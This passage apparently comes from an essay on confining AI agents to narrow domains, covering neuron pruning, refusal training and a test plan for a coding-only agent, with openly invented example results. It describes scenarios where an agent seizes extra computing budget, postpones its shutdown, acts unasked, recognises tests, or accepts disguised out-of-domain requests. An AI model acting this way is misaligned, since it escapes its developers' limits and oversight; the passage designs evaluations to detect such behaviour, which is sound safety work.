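Removing neurons worked better after the researchers had trained the network for 10,000 more steps on the wanted skill alone, with a penalty that pushed all of a neuron's weights towards zero unless the neuron was needed. They could then remove more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and the unwanted skill did not return however many they removed.

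It is unclear whether this would work in a language model. The team also cut down Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in predicting Python code. After further training, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model has no easily separable set of Python neurons. Cutting down the general model also took less data than training a small one from scratch, so starting from a generalist may be the most efficient way to make a specialist. But the researchers did not test the models outside Python, so how narrow they were is unknown. The method in *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor* (2024) keeps weights that matter for general language ability as well as those that matter for medicine or law, which makes its specialists more useful but is a poor way to confine them to one domain.

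Yunis and colleagues did not retrain their models to see whether the models would start doing the tasks they had declined. Their evidence shows that developers can make refusal fairly reliable, but not how long it would last under further training.

### A test plan for a coding-only agent

A developer who wants to train an open model on software tasks, and wants it to plan only on those tasks, should define the boundary before training. For example, the developer could define a software task as work that changes a repository the user has named. It is then clear in advance whether automating a political campaign counts as a software task.

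The developer then needs four copies of the model:

- the base model
- a control copy, which has learned the harness through one-step tasks only
- a copy trained on code
- a confined copy, which has also learned to decline other work

Training the code copy several times with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

All four copies attempt tasks in simulated settings that involve no programming, such as organising a conference by e-mail or running a warehouse. Each copy has the same token limit and works in both the training harness and an unfamiliar one. Comparing success rates before and after training tests whether competence is narrow. One-step tasks in the same settings show whether a copy that fails can still use the tools.

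To test planning, the developer pauses each of 200 tasks halfway and continues it in two versions. In one, something happens that matters to the objective, such as the conference venue cancelling. In the other, the change is irrelevant, such as the venue adopting a new logo. A planner should revise its remaining steps after the cancellation and carry on after the new logo. The difference between the two revision rates serves as a planning score. With invented results, it might look like this:

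| Copy | Revises after a relevant change | Revises after an irrelevant change | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Control | 34% | 11% | 23 |
| Trained on code | 62% | 12% | 50 |

The score rose by 30 points after training on code, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 41 if the samples are independent. Familiarity with the harness explains little of this gain, because the control copy gained only three points. The base model's score of 20 is clearly above zero, so the model could already do some planning outside software before the training.

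Two more tests distinguish planning on request from more worrying behaviour. In the first, the developer gives the agent material from outside its domain, such as a forwarded news article, with its tools switched on but no task attached, and counts how often it begins a series of actions unasked. In the second, a simulated task gives the agent an unauthorised way to increase its computing budget or postpone its shutdown, which helps achieve the objective in only half of the versions. An agent that takes this option more often when it helps is probably using knowledge about power to plan. The developer should run this test on software tasks too, since computing resources are part of that domain.

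If the agent never takes the option in 300 attempts, its true rate of taking it could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million sessions. It may also have avoided the option because it recognised the test.

Finally, the developer asks the confined copy for out-of-domain work, both openly and disguised as programming. The developer then retrains both the confined copy and, for comparison, the base model on 50, 200 and 1,000 harmless sessions of office work. If the confined copy recovers a planning score of 50 after 50 sessions and the base model needs 1,000, the confinement had only hidden what the code training added.

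| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Success outside software stays high or rises | Narrow competence |
| The planning score outside software is clearly above zero | Confined planning |
| The agent starts a series of actions outside software unasked | Confined planning, and the assumption that the agent has no aims of its own there |
| The agent takes more computing power or delays shutdown mainly when this helps | The hope that it lacks strategic awareness |
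| The confined copy accepts disguised requests | Refusal as a means of confinement |
| Planning returns after very little retraining | The claim that confinement removed the ability |

The cheapest of these measurements is the base model's planning score, which the developer can take before paying for any reinforcement learning. If the score is already well above zero, training only on code is very unlikely to produce an agent that plans only in code. In that case, the developer would do better to decide early which tools and permissions the agent can do without.
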